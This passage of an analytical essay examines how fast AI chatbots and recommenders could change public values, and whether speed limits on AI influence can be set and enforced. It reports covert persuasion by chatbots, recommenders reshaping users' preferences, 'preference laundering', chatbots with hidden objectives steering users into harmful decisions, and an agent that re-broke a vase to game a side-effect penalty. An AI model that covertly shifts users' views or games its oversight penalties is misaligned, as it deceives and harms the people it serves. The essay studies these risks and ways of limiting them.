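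Estimates of how many Americans AI reaches vary widely with what is counted. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60 percent read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* puts the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week at 19 percent in August 2026, up from 8 percent in March.

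A single company's model may reach far fewer people. The research group Epoch AI estimated that about 4 percent of American adults used Claude in a given week in spring 2026. Reach also depends on the subject. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8 percent had asked a chatbot about that year's elections. If the other factors were equal, an influence that reached 60 percent of adults would move national opinion 15 times as much as one that reached 4 percent.

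The average induced shift and the reach have to cover the same people. The 1 point in Velez and colleagues' trial is an average over everyone who used the covert chatbot, including the 40 percent who never saw basic income mentioned. The matching reach is the share of the population that uses such a chatbot, not the share that hears its argument. Participants assigned to the covert chatbot were 51 percentage points more likely to have it argue its side at least once. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for the people it argued with. Multiplying 0.034 by 0.51 would be a mistake, because the average already includes the people it didn't argue with.

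Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up on persistence and found that 14 percent of the effect of one open conversation remained after about ten months. The opposing shift is the least understood, because most experiments give each participant only one persuader.

### One point in eight weeks

Suppose that every adult in a country uses a chatbot that argues for basic income, and that it moves support by 1 point in eight weeks. If it does so again in each of the following eight-week periods, and nothing fades or pushes back, the speed is:

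1 point × (52 weeks ÷ 8 weeks) = 6.5 points per year

That is more than twice the Greek figure, but multiplying by 6.5 also multiplies the uncertainty. The trial's confidence interval, from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, becomes −10 to +24 points per year. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect and with a change faster than any national trend on record.

The table uses the same central estimate throughout and shows the result if AI reaches only half of the population, if only one third of each shift lasts, or if both are true.

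| Reach | Share of each shift that lasts | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All | 6.5 |
| Half | All | 3.3 |
| Everyone | One third | 2.2 |
| Half | One third | 1.1 |

If the chatbot reaches half of adults and a third of its effect persists, values change much more slowly than the Greek figure, and more slowly than religion has lost importance for Americans (1.7 points per year). The change is still slightly faster than the average rise in approval of working wives since 1936. Close to half of American adults use chatbots, though they don't all use the same one.

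The last two rows assume that a third of each shift lasts for good. But suppose that two thirds of whatever remains disappears every eight weeks. The first point shrinks to a third of a point, then to a ninth, while the chatbot adds a new point each time. The total then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = shift per period ÷ (1 − share remaining after each period) = 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5 points

After ten years, the chatbot would have moved the whole population by about 22 points if a third of each shift lasted permanently, but by only 1.5 points if the fading continued. An experiment that measured persistence only once, after eight weeks, could not tell these two cases apart. Doing so requires at least two follow-ups, the later one long after the first.

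The existing follow-ups suggest something in between. In Velez and colleagues' secondary experiment, on social media, about 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks. At that rate, practically nothing would be left after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14 percent in their study. The topics and methods differ, but much of an effect may fade within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. If 14 percent of each 1-point shift were permanent, a chatbot that reached half of the population would produce a lasting change of about 0.5 points per year, which is about as fast as Americans have stopped attending religious services.

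### Why the pace may not hold

Velez and colleagues' data provide little support for extrapolating the effect in a straight line. They asked participants one of their basic income questions in seven weekly surveys and found no detectable effect in any of them, nor any clear sign of growth. However, each weekly estimate had a margin of error about as large as the final effect, so the surveys could easily have missed a slow, steady rise.

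Exposure was not steady either. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, and the share eventually reached 60 percent. They estimate that reaching that level without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

Even with steady exposure, AI would eventually run out of people to persuade. At 6.5 points per year, support that started at 50 percent would reach 100 percent in less than eight years. The most easily persuaded people probably change their minds first, so the change should slow long before then. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed little with a proposal and 3.7 points among those who already agreed more, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move.

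Repeating a persuasive message may not make up for the fading of its effect. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a study in which 2,588 people received either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. Researchers followed them for up to ten weeks. Repeated messages made the persuasion last longer, but only in the short term.

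Stronger persuasion could also reduce reach, so the factors in the formula are not independent. Participants in Velez and colleagues' trial rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than one that discussed a neutral topic. The covert chatbot scored only 0.13 higher than the ordinary one, but its users were still less willing to keep using the platform. A company that made its chatbot argue harder might shift each user's views further but lose some users. Others would hear the opposite case from friends or a competitor's chatbot.

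Finally, basic income is a policy opinion, while the importance of religion is much closer to a value. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because politicians have paid it little attention and few Americans have a settled view on it. Someone who has prayed every day for 40 years has a habit and a community that keep their view in place. One of the trial's three questions, whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, came closer to a value, but the 1-point figure comes from the question about a payment of $1,500 a month. Other policy opinions that few people had thought about would be a fairer historical comparison, and those may have moved much faster than views on religion.

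### Years of change in a week

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues have already expressed the effect of a short experiment in years of ordinary change. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), they studied how the order of posts on X (formerly Twitter) affects Americans' feelings towards the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

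Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before they saw it. A language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension treated a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election. The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added hostile posts that matched participants' own politics to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study. The first group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw 23 percent more than its own. Three-quarters of participants said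 they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards people in the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made these ratings 2.11 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with 3 and 3.6 years of change in American partisan hostility, respectively.

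The calculation divides the effect by the historical speed:

equivalent years = experimental shift ÷ historical change per year

Equating 2.11 degrees with three years of change implies a historical speed of about 0.7 degrees per year. The comparison conveys the size of the effect better than "two degrees out of 100" does, but it sounds more exact than it is. The confidence interval for the warmer ratings runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which at that speed is anywhere from a few months to nearly six years of change.

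The answer also depends on which historical speed the researchers use. Piccardi and colleagues cite an earlier example of the method, Santoro and Broockman's *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022), which equated 9 degrees with over two decades of change, or less than 0.45 degrees per year. At that speed, 2.11 degrees would equal at least about 4.7 years of change.

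A bigger problem is that experimental effects often fade, while historical change lasts. Santoro and Broockman paired Democrats with Republicans they did not know and had them talk by video for about 12 minutes about their perfect day. Those who knew that their partner supported the other party rated its voters 9 degrees warmer than those who had not been told, but three months later the difference had vanished. The conversations had seemingly erased two decades of hostility, but a nation's opinion does not shift that far in 12 minutes and then return within three months.

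This fading is typical. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined the results of 77 attempts to reduce partisan hostility and found an average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. At Piccardi and colleagues' historical speed, a 5.4-point change would take nearly eight years. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), the team that combined the 77 results also gave 3,500 people several treatments at once and more than 5,000 people repeated treatments. Neither approach produced significantly larger or longer-lasting effects.

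Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether their effect lasted. They add that a platform could rerank its feed continuously, so the effect would not need to outlast the treatment. That is a reasonable reply, but the important unknown is then what a year of reranking would do. It might keep users 2 degrees warmer, make them 10 degrees warmer, or have no effect once they got used to the new feed. The weekly pace can't be extrapolated to a year, because 2.11 degrees per week would add up to about 110 degrees on a scale that stops at 100.

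The comparison is therefore useful for describing the size of a shift, but not its speed or durability. It also does not describe a national shift, because the participants were all desktop users of X who identified with a party and whose feeds contained at least 5 percent posts about politics or social issues. That last condition excluded about a quarter of the people screened. Estimating the effect on the country would require multiplying the measured effect by the share of Americans who resemble the participants.

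### When shifts cancel

National opinion moves only if more people shift one way than the other. The 1-point shift in Velez and colleagues' trial measures how far people moved away from their own view and towards the opposing view the chatbot argued. If basic income had as many supporters as opponents and both groups moved equally far, national support would not change.

In the trial, opponents of basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters moved 0.022 away from it, perhaps because arguments in favour were easier to work into the chatbot's replies. If the two groups were the same size, average support would rise by half the difference between these shifts, or about 0.018, which is roughly half the trial's main result. The calculation of 6.5 points per year therefore holds only for a chatbot that pushes everyone in the same direction.

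With many users, even large shifts cancel if their directions are random. The average shift would then typically be about:

spread of individual shifts ÷ √(number of users)

Suppose chatbots move a million people by amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points and no overall direction. The average shift would be around 0.01 points. A chatbot that moved each person half a point in one direction would shift the average 50 times as far, although hardly any user would notice the difference.

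The shifts cancel out only if they are independent, and one company's decision can make millions of conversations lean the same way. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were hard to miss, but a slight preference in how a model describes family duty or ambition would be much harder to spot.

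Competition between companies protects against AI pushing everyone's values in the same direction only if the companies' models differ. Rahman and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in nearly the same direction, at least briefly. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions with a European, a Chinese and an American model, and found that the models' effects on group opinion were highly correlated. The simulation is weak evidence because language models also played the people, and language models may resemble each other more than they resemble humans.

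*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) gives a reason to expect AI to shift people in a common direction. Language models learn to predict likely text, so they tend to reproduce common ways of writing and thinking, and people who rely on them may absorb these patterns. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a formal model to show how writers who repeatedly use the same assistant can become more alike. Each writer may benefit from being easier to understand, while the population loses variety. This result concerns language, and it is unknown whether values change in the same way.

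Rival campaigns with equally persuasive AI might cancel each other out too. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could favor one side by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. If a model helped only one side, the two sides would not have equal influence even if they had equal access to it.

A stable average can also hide real effects. A chatbot that agreed with everyone might make supporters of a policy more supportive and opponents more opposed, which would push the two sides further apart without changing the average. A chatbot that argued against everyone might instead make both sides less sure of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests that the second effect is more likely. To detect either effect, a survey would have to record how strongly people hold their views and how widely those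 views differ.

### Finding AI's share of a real trend

Researchers could also start from a national trend and estimate how much of it AI caused. This would work best if AI reached some places before others, as Globo's signal did in Brazil. Suppose an AI tutor reaches the schools of one region in 2027 and those of a similar region in 2029. Between 2026 and 2028, the share of pupils who say that obedience matters falls from 50 to 42 percent in the first region and from 50 to 45 percent in the second. If the two regions would otherwise have changed equally fast, the tutor caused an estimated 3 points of the first region's 8-point fall.

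Researchers would have to ask the same question several times before the tutor arrives, to check that answers in the two regions were already changing in parallel. Kearney and Levine made no such check when they credited *16 and Pregnant* with a fall in births that may have had other causes.

Samples must be much larger than those of most national surveys. With 1,500 people per region in each round, the margin of error for the difference between the two changes is about 5 points, so the 3-point effect could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 38,000 people per region in each round.

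Panels make the task easier because interviewing the same people each round removes much of the variation between individuals. If people's answers correlate at 0.7 from one round to the next, 1,500 people per region give a margin of just under 3 points. A panel can also record when each person starts using AI and what they thought beforehand. However, people choose when to start, and their reason for starting may itself affect their values. A man who turns to a chatbot after a divorce may change his view of marriage because of the divorce.

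Random assignment solves this problem. Velez and colleagues could check that it worked in their trial because two of the three groups had used the same unmodified assistant before the final conversations. Those two groups' opinions on basic income differed by only 0.009 standard deviations, well within chance. AI companies could run similar tests at a much larger scale by giving a new feature, such as memory of past conversations, to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else. That would measure the feature's effect on people who already use AI, which may be a small part of AI's total effect.

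Measuring the total effect requires a comparison with people whom AI has not influenced, and they are becoming harder to find. About half of American adults still don't use chatbots, but the share who read AI Overviews is 11 points higher than the share who use chatbots, so at least a fifth of the non-users must be reading AI-written text in their search results. Others read it in colleagues' emails or hear a chatbot's argument from a friend.

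AI's indirect influence on non-users makes its effect look smaller than it is when they are compared with users. If AI moves users by 3 points and non-users by 1, comparing the two groups shows an effect of 2 points. If both groups have later moved by 3 points, the comparison shows no effect, although the whole population has changed. The few people who still avoid AI will also be unusual in other ways, perhaps older or more religious, so they will be a poor guide to how everyone else would have changed without AI.

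Once most people use chatbots, researchers could pay randomly chosen people to give them up for a year. But those people would still have teachers, doctors and friends who used chatbots, so the experiment would miss any influence that had spread through the whole society. People who don't yet use AI can still provide a baseline, but only if surveys record their values before they start.

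## Where could a limit on the speed of AI influence be set?

Even a perfect measurement of how fast AI changes people's values would not show what speed is too fast. Computer scientists have proposed ways to build a limit on influence into an AI system, but they do not specify how large it should be. The limit can be based on historical speeds of value change, though three plausible candidates range from 0.8 to 2.8 points per year.

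### Penalizing predicted shifts

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender system trained to maximize clicks over the long run can get more of them by changing what its users like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting this change before deployment, comparing it with the change expected without the system, and penalizing the difference during training.

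In their model, an item's value to a user at time *t* depends on how well it matches the user's preferences:

value = *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is a list of numbers describing the item's features, and *u*ₜ lists how much the user currently likes each feature. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives the value.

A company can observe which items it offered and which one the user chose, but not the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network on past choices to estimate a user's preferences at each step. An assumed rule converts these estimates into predicted choices, giving items that better match the user's preferences a higher chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the network until the predictions resemble the real choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use the network to simulate a choice from the new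 system's list, add that choice to the user's history, and repeat.

They then measure how far the predicted preferences have moved from a comparison path:

distance = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item to the user − its value on the comparison path)

Suppose a recommender leads a man who watched cookery videos to follow conspiracy channels. He now values a conspiracy video at 8 but would otherwise have valued it at 1. That video adds 7 to the distance between his current preferences and the ones he would have had.

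Carroll and colleagues use two comparison paths. On one, the user's preferences never change. On the other, which the researchers call the "natural" shift, preferences change as they would if the user saw randomly chosen items, which stands in for having no recommender. The penalized recommender's training score adds up what its items are worth to the user now and what they would have been worth on each comparison path.

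The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the space of possible preferences, so that manipulation would be advantageous. The table gives the average total value of the chosen items over ten steps, measured against three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
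|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes the long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes the next choice, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Maximizes the long run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system without the penalty pleased its users most, but only after changing their preferences. With their original preferences, they would have found its choices worthless. Adding the penalty fixed this but reduced the value users got at the time by about 30 percent. We should expect some improvement because the training rewarded the same scores that the table reports.

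The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on the network's simulated users. The penalized system's three scores totaled 15.5, and the unpenalized system's totaled 3.4. But the network estimated the unpenalized total at 7.2, more than twice the true figure. It still ranked the two systems correctly, which is enough for choosing between them. Enforcing a limit, however, requires knowing the size of a shift, which the network estimated much less reliably.

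Carroll and colleagues warn that real users' preferences may change in more complicated ways. They also note that what they call "preferences" are momentary likings, which do not capture what a person wants in the long term, so the method is still some way from measuring values.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the penalty ignores whether users welcome the change. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for them would be helping him, but the penalty would count against it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that systems tell people how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They concede that a system might also change people's meta-preferences, meaning their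 preferences about their own preferences.

### A budget and a ceiling

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose explicit limits instead of a penalty. They argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One of their five constraints, "bounded influence", compares people's preferences under the AI system with a baseline. Write Δ(*t*) for the distance at time *t* between the average preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline. A system is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

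Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*max at every time *t*

The sum of the distances over the whole period must stay within a budget, *B*, and the distance at any one time must stay under a ceiling, *δ*max.

Kanwal and Tran present the ceiling as a limit on the speed of change, but strictly it limits how far people are from the baseline at a given time. Suppose the ceiling is 5 points. A chatbot that moves its users 4 points on the first day and keeps them there never breaches it. Another that moves them half a point per month breaches it in the eleventh month, although it works far more slowly. A true speed limit would restrict how much the gap changes between one step and the next:

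|gap(*t*) − gap(*t* − 1)| ≤ *v*

Here the gap is the average with the AI system minus the average under the baseline, and *v* is the highest permitted speed.

The budget takes account of how long a shift lasts. If each step is a month, a 4-point gap that closes after one month uses 4 units, and one that lasts a year uses 48. The same conversation can therefore meet one condition and fail the other. Rahman and colleagues found a brief shift in value priorities of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. At the 0.07 standard deviations per decade seen in long-running panels, that is roughly five decades of change or more, which would exceed almost any ceiling based on history. But the shift faded so quickly that it would use very little of the budget.

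Kanwal and Tran do not say how large the budget or the ceiling should be, how to measure the distance, or which baseline to use. They describe these as open research questions that involve moral commitments as well as facts.

### Compared with what?

Whether an AI stays within a limit can depend on the baseline. Suppose that half the pupils in a school think it important to obey their parents, and that after a year with an AI tutor the share is 44 percent. In similar schools, the share fell to 49 percent without any tutor and to 43 percent with human tutors. The average decline over the last decade, 2 points per year, predicts 48 percent. The result with the AI tutor therefore differs by 5 points from the schools without tutors, by 1 point from the schools with human tutors, and by 4 points from the historical trend. If the limit is 2 points, the AI tutor passes only when compared with human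 tutors.

Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education and minimal intervention for some other settings. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone may also harm people.

A past trend is the easiest baseline to calculate, but it assumes that values would keep changing at the same pace. Had American support for same-sex marriage kept rising after 2022 at its average pace since 1996, it would have reached about 78 percent by 2026, whereas Gallup found 65 percent. Measured against that trend, support fell short by 13 points, or more than 3 points per year, which is twice the speed of the actual fall. A trend that includes recent years also includes AI's influence, so each year's shift would make the next year's look more normal.

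*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) had already described a simpler version of this problem, in which software agents were meant to complete tasks in small simulated worlds without causing needless damage. One obvious baseline for measuring damage is the world as it was at the start. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent penalized for irreversible changes from that baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. An AI system that had to keep people close to their original values would have a similar incentive to stop them from changing for any reason, including growing up.

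Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it was penalized for differences from the baseline, in which the vase was broken. By the same logic, a chatbot rewarded for talking someone out of a prejudice could reduce its later penalties by restoring the prejudice.

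Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that step. They also project the step's effects into the future, so that the penalty covers delayed consequences. Of the three baselines, this comes closest to a speed limit. But each comparison starts from the state that earlier steps produced, so a limit on single steps alone would let a chatbot move someone a tenth of a point every day for years.

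### When doing nothing is the only acceptable policy

Perhaps a system could do without a numerical limit if every version of the person it might produce would approve of its behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what this would require. They describe each set of preferences a person could come to have as a separate reward function, *θ*, which scores the system's actions. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is "unambiguously desirable" if:

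expected score of the policy under *θ* ≥ expected score of doing nothing under *θ*, for every *θ*

One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see them now, but he would always want to if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. A policy that shows them fails by the present Bob's standards, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing, which always passes because the test compares every policy with it.

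Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that lets a system do anything useful as long as preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This sets the limit on influence at zero. In most of their examples, doing nothing was again the only optimal policy under this rule.

These results still allow an AI system to act in some cases. Some influence may benefit a person by the standards of all their possible preferences, and the 2024 paper mentions that people may use educational assistants and therapy chatbots in order to be influenced. But where a person's possible preferences conflict, a useful system will probably have to do something that one version of the person would reject, and someone then has to decide how much of this to tolerate. Inaction is also hard to define for a chatbot, since refusing to answer a question about divorce could affect the user's decision.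 Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence in such cases.

### Three limits from history

The lowest of the three historical candidates is the pace of cohort replacement, which is about 0.8 points per year if the gap between new adults and those who die is 40 points. The actual pace varies by subject. *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia* (Downey, 2023) estimates that replacement alone would have changed American views of same-sex relations by about 12 points since 1987, or roughly 0.3 points per year, while people changing their minds would alone have shifted them by about 29 points.

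A limit could instead match the effect of earlier media. For example, cable television lowered Indian women's acceptance of wife-beating by 2.7 points in its first year. That figure is imprecise, and if the change happened only once, spreading it over a decade gives 0.27 points per year. A limit based on media could therefore be the strictest of the three or nearly the loosest.

The highest candidate for the limit is 2.8 points per year, the rate at which the importance of religion fell in Greece over a decade. This was the fastest ten-year change for any country in Gallup's figures. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose almost as fast, from 40 percent in 2008 to 67 percent in 2018, according to Gallup.

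Such speeds are exceptional. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld compared the change in support for same-sex marriage with changes in all the attitudes covered by two long-running American surveys. Support for same-sex marriage rose by more than 47 points between 1988 and 2016, while attitudes to abortion rights stayed stable, which is more typical. A limit based on the fastest decade would therefore let AI change most values much faster than they have ever changed.

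### Testing the limits on known cases

A useful limit should catch a covert campaign without catching ordinary historical change. The table applies each candidate limit to three historical cases and one covert campaign. Flagging a historical case counts as a false alarm because no hidden persuader was driving the change.

Converting the fall in English births into points per year requires an assumption about how many fewer children couples had after changing their minds. The birth rate fell by about 34 percent between 1876 and 1914. If couples who came to accept family limitation then had no children, 34 percent of couples must have changed their minds, or 0.9 points per year. If every couple changed its mind and had a third fewer children, the figure is 2.6 points per year. Assumptions between these two give speeds within that range, provided that the whole fall came from changed minds.

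The covert campaign's 0.5 points per year is projected from the trial by Velez and colleagues, assuming that the chatbot reaches half of all adults and that 14 percent of each shift lasts.

| Case | Points per year | Replacement limit, 0.8 | Media limit, 2.7 | Fastest-decade limit, 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, United States, 2008–2018 | 2.7 | False alarm | Borderline | No alarm |
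| Births, England and Wales, 1876–1914 | 0.9 to 2.6 | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Importance of religion, United States, 2015–2025 | 1.7 | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Covert chatbot campaign | 0.5 | Miss | Miss | Miss |

All three limits miss the covert campaign, and the strictest also raises a false alarm on every historical case. No limit could catch the campaign without also flagging every historical change, because the campaign is slower than all of them. The highest limit raises no false alarms, but this isn't evidence in its favour, because it was set at the speed of the fastest past decade.

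The campaign's speed is very uncertain. If everyone used the chatbot and every shift lasted, opinion would move by 6.5 points per year and exceed all three limits. If half of adults used it, about a quarter of each shift would have to last to exceed the replacement limit, and about 86 percent to exceed the fastest-decade limit. But anyone running such a campaign could slow it to stay within a published limit. At 0.7 points per year, it would still move opinion by 14 points in 20 years.

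The results also depend on the period over which speed is measured. Between May 2008 and May 2019, support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's yearly polls changed by more than 2.8 points in eight of the 11 intervals, twice downwards. With about 1,000 people per poll, sampling error alone can produce a difference of 4.4 points, so most of these changes could have been due to chance. Averaging over ten years removes most of this noise, but a regulator would then have to wait a decade to learn that the limit had been passed. Averaging also hides sudden changes, such as the sharp fall in English births that began in 1877.

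Many of the false alarms would disappear if the limits applied only to change caused by AI, as Kanwal and Tran's do. A rapid change in Americans' views of religion, for example, would not exceed a limit unless AI had caused it. A limit of 0.8 points would also have a clear meaning, because AI could add as much change each year as cohort replacement does when cohorts differ by 40 points.

Enforcing that limit would require very large experiments. Velez and colleagues' estimate of 1 point, based on 2,566 people who completed the final survey, had a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Reducing the margin to 0.8 points with the same design would take about 28,000 people, and even then a shift exactly at the limit would be barely distinguishable from zero.

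### One person or a whole population

Percentage points per year measure change across a population. One person's answer to a yes-or-no question can only move by 0 or 100 points, so a limit for individuals needs a finer measure, such as agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, a law could allow an AI system to move any one person by up to 5 points a year on that scale, and the national average by up to 0.8 points.

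A chatbot that everyone uses and that moves each person by 2 points stays well within the individual limit but moves the country by more than twice the legal national limit. A companion chatbot used by 1 percent of the population could move each of its users by 40 points, eight times the individual limit, while moving the national average by only 0.4 points, half the national limit. A system therefore has to meet both limits, and neither limit can be calculated from the other without knowing how many people use the system and how unevenly it affects them.

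Kanwal and Tran's formula compares average preferences. If the averages covered all users, the formula would show no divergence for a chatbot that moved half of its users up by 20 points and the other half down by 20. Measuring each person's distance from the baseline before averaging would reveal these shifts. A national figure can also hide a fast change in one group. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2026, or more than 5 points per year. The national figure fell by 2.3 points per year, below the fastest-decade limit.

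Limits on single systems would not restrict their combined effect. If five companies' chatbots each moved the national average by 0.5 points per year in the same direction, all five would comply with the 0.8-point limit, but the average would move by 2.5 points per year. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that people's preferences also influence one another, so a limit for a population can't simply be a collection of limits for individuals.

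Individual limits are harder to check because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the AI system. A randomized trial measures the average effect on a group. For one person, a company would have to rely on a forecast like the one in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study. Even in a simple simulation, that study's network misjudged one system by a factor of two.

Checking single conversations would be easier, but it could catch the wrong ones. The participants in Velez and colleagues' covert group had about 65 conversations each, and on average only two or three of them mentioned basic income, so an inspector who picked conversations at random would have found nothing suspicious in about 95 percent of them. The single open conversation, in which the persuasion was easy to notice, moved opinion by 21 points and would have exceeded almost any limit.

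## Is rapid value change manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but none of their main accounts makes speed a condition. A speed limit would have stopped the chatbot that argued openly about basic income, even though the one that hid its purpose seems more manipulative.

### Hidden influence, mistakes and carelessness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A shopper who knows a shop assistant earns a commission can discount the assistant's praise for an expensive coat. If the assistant poses as another customer, the shopper has no reason to discount it.

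*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that covertly steer users towards a hidden objective. It cites an experiment in which chatbots with hidden objectives led people into harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use.

But some manipulators hide nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent can see both the pressure and its purpose. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that this isn't manipulation. They argue that if the parent can't resist, the teenager has used coercion, and that otherwise giving in is still the parent's own decision.

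Other philosophers judge whether an influence is manipulative by what it does to a person's reasoning. Requiring manipulation to bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, would exclude guilt trips, while counting every appeal to something other than reasons would include dressing up for a job interview. Robert Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief or guilt out of proportion to what the person did. In a 2025 version of the account, the mistake can also be giving in against one's better judgement. This would cover some worn-down parents, but not any who sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

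Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes open but always careless. On this view, manipulators don't care whether their methods show people good reasons to think or act differently. Carelessness is easier to attribute to an AI system's makers than an intention to deceive is. A company may train a recommender to keep people watching without checking whether the recommender's methods give them good reasons to watch.

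Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, also deny that manipulation must be hidden. They think influence is manipulative if it undermines a person's power to make choices that advance that person's own goals, for example by preying on their emotions or biases to change their behaviour. Many biases affect us even when we know about them. They consider manipulation more serious when it is more successful and when it leads to a worse choice than the person would otherwise have made. Neither factor depends on how long the influence takes.

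Shlomo Cohen's account of manipulation comes closest to including speed. He argues that manipulation has typical features but no exact definition. One of these features is that the influence differs from what we would expect in the situation. But a sudden change of mind may be unexpected even when the influence that caused it is ordinary.

### Fast and innocent, slow and manipulative

Suppose a man has always opposed same-sex marriage. One evening, his oldest friend comes out to him as gay and says he has lived with another man for years. The man realizes that much of what he believed about gay couples was false, and by morning he no longer opposes same-sex marriage. His friend changed his mind by telling him something true and relevant.

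Manipulation, by contrast, can take years. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which an AI system gradually shifts what users want in commercially or politically valuable directions while seeming to serve their wishes. A slow pace helps to hide this, because someone who changes slightly each month may never notice. Gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgement, can also leave them more vulnerable to later manipulation.

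The table applies three of the accounts to invented cases.

| Case | Time taken | Hidden influence? | Induced mistake? | Undermined power to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's news changes a man's view of same-sex marriage | One night | No | No | No |
| A faked video turns a voter against immigrants | Ten minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A teenager nags until a parent buys a phone | Two months | No | Yes, if the parent acts against their better judgement | Yes, if the nagging wears down the parent's ability to choose |
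| A chatbot secretly funded by advertisers uses misleading stories to make a user value luxury | Five years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A woman reads widely and loses her faith | Five years | No | No | No |

Under all three accounts, the faked video and the five-year advertising campaign are manipulation, but the cases of the friend and the reader are not. Speed is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

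### When speed is a reason for suspicion

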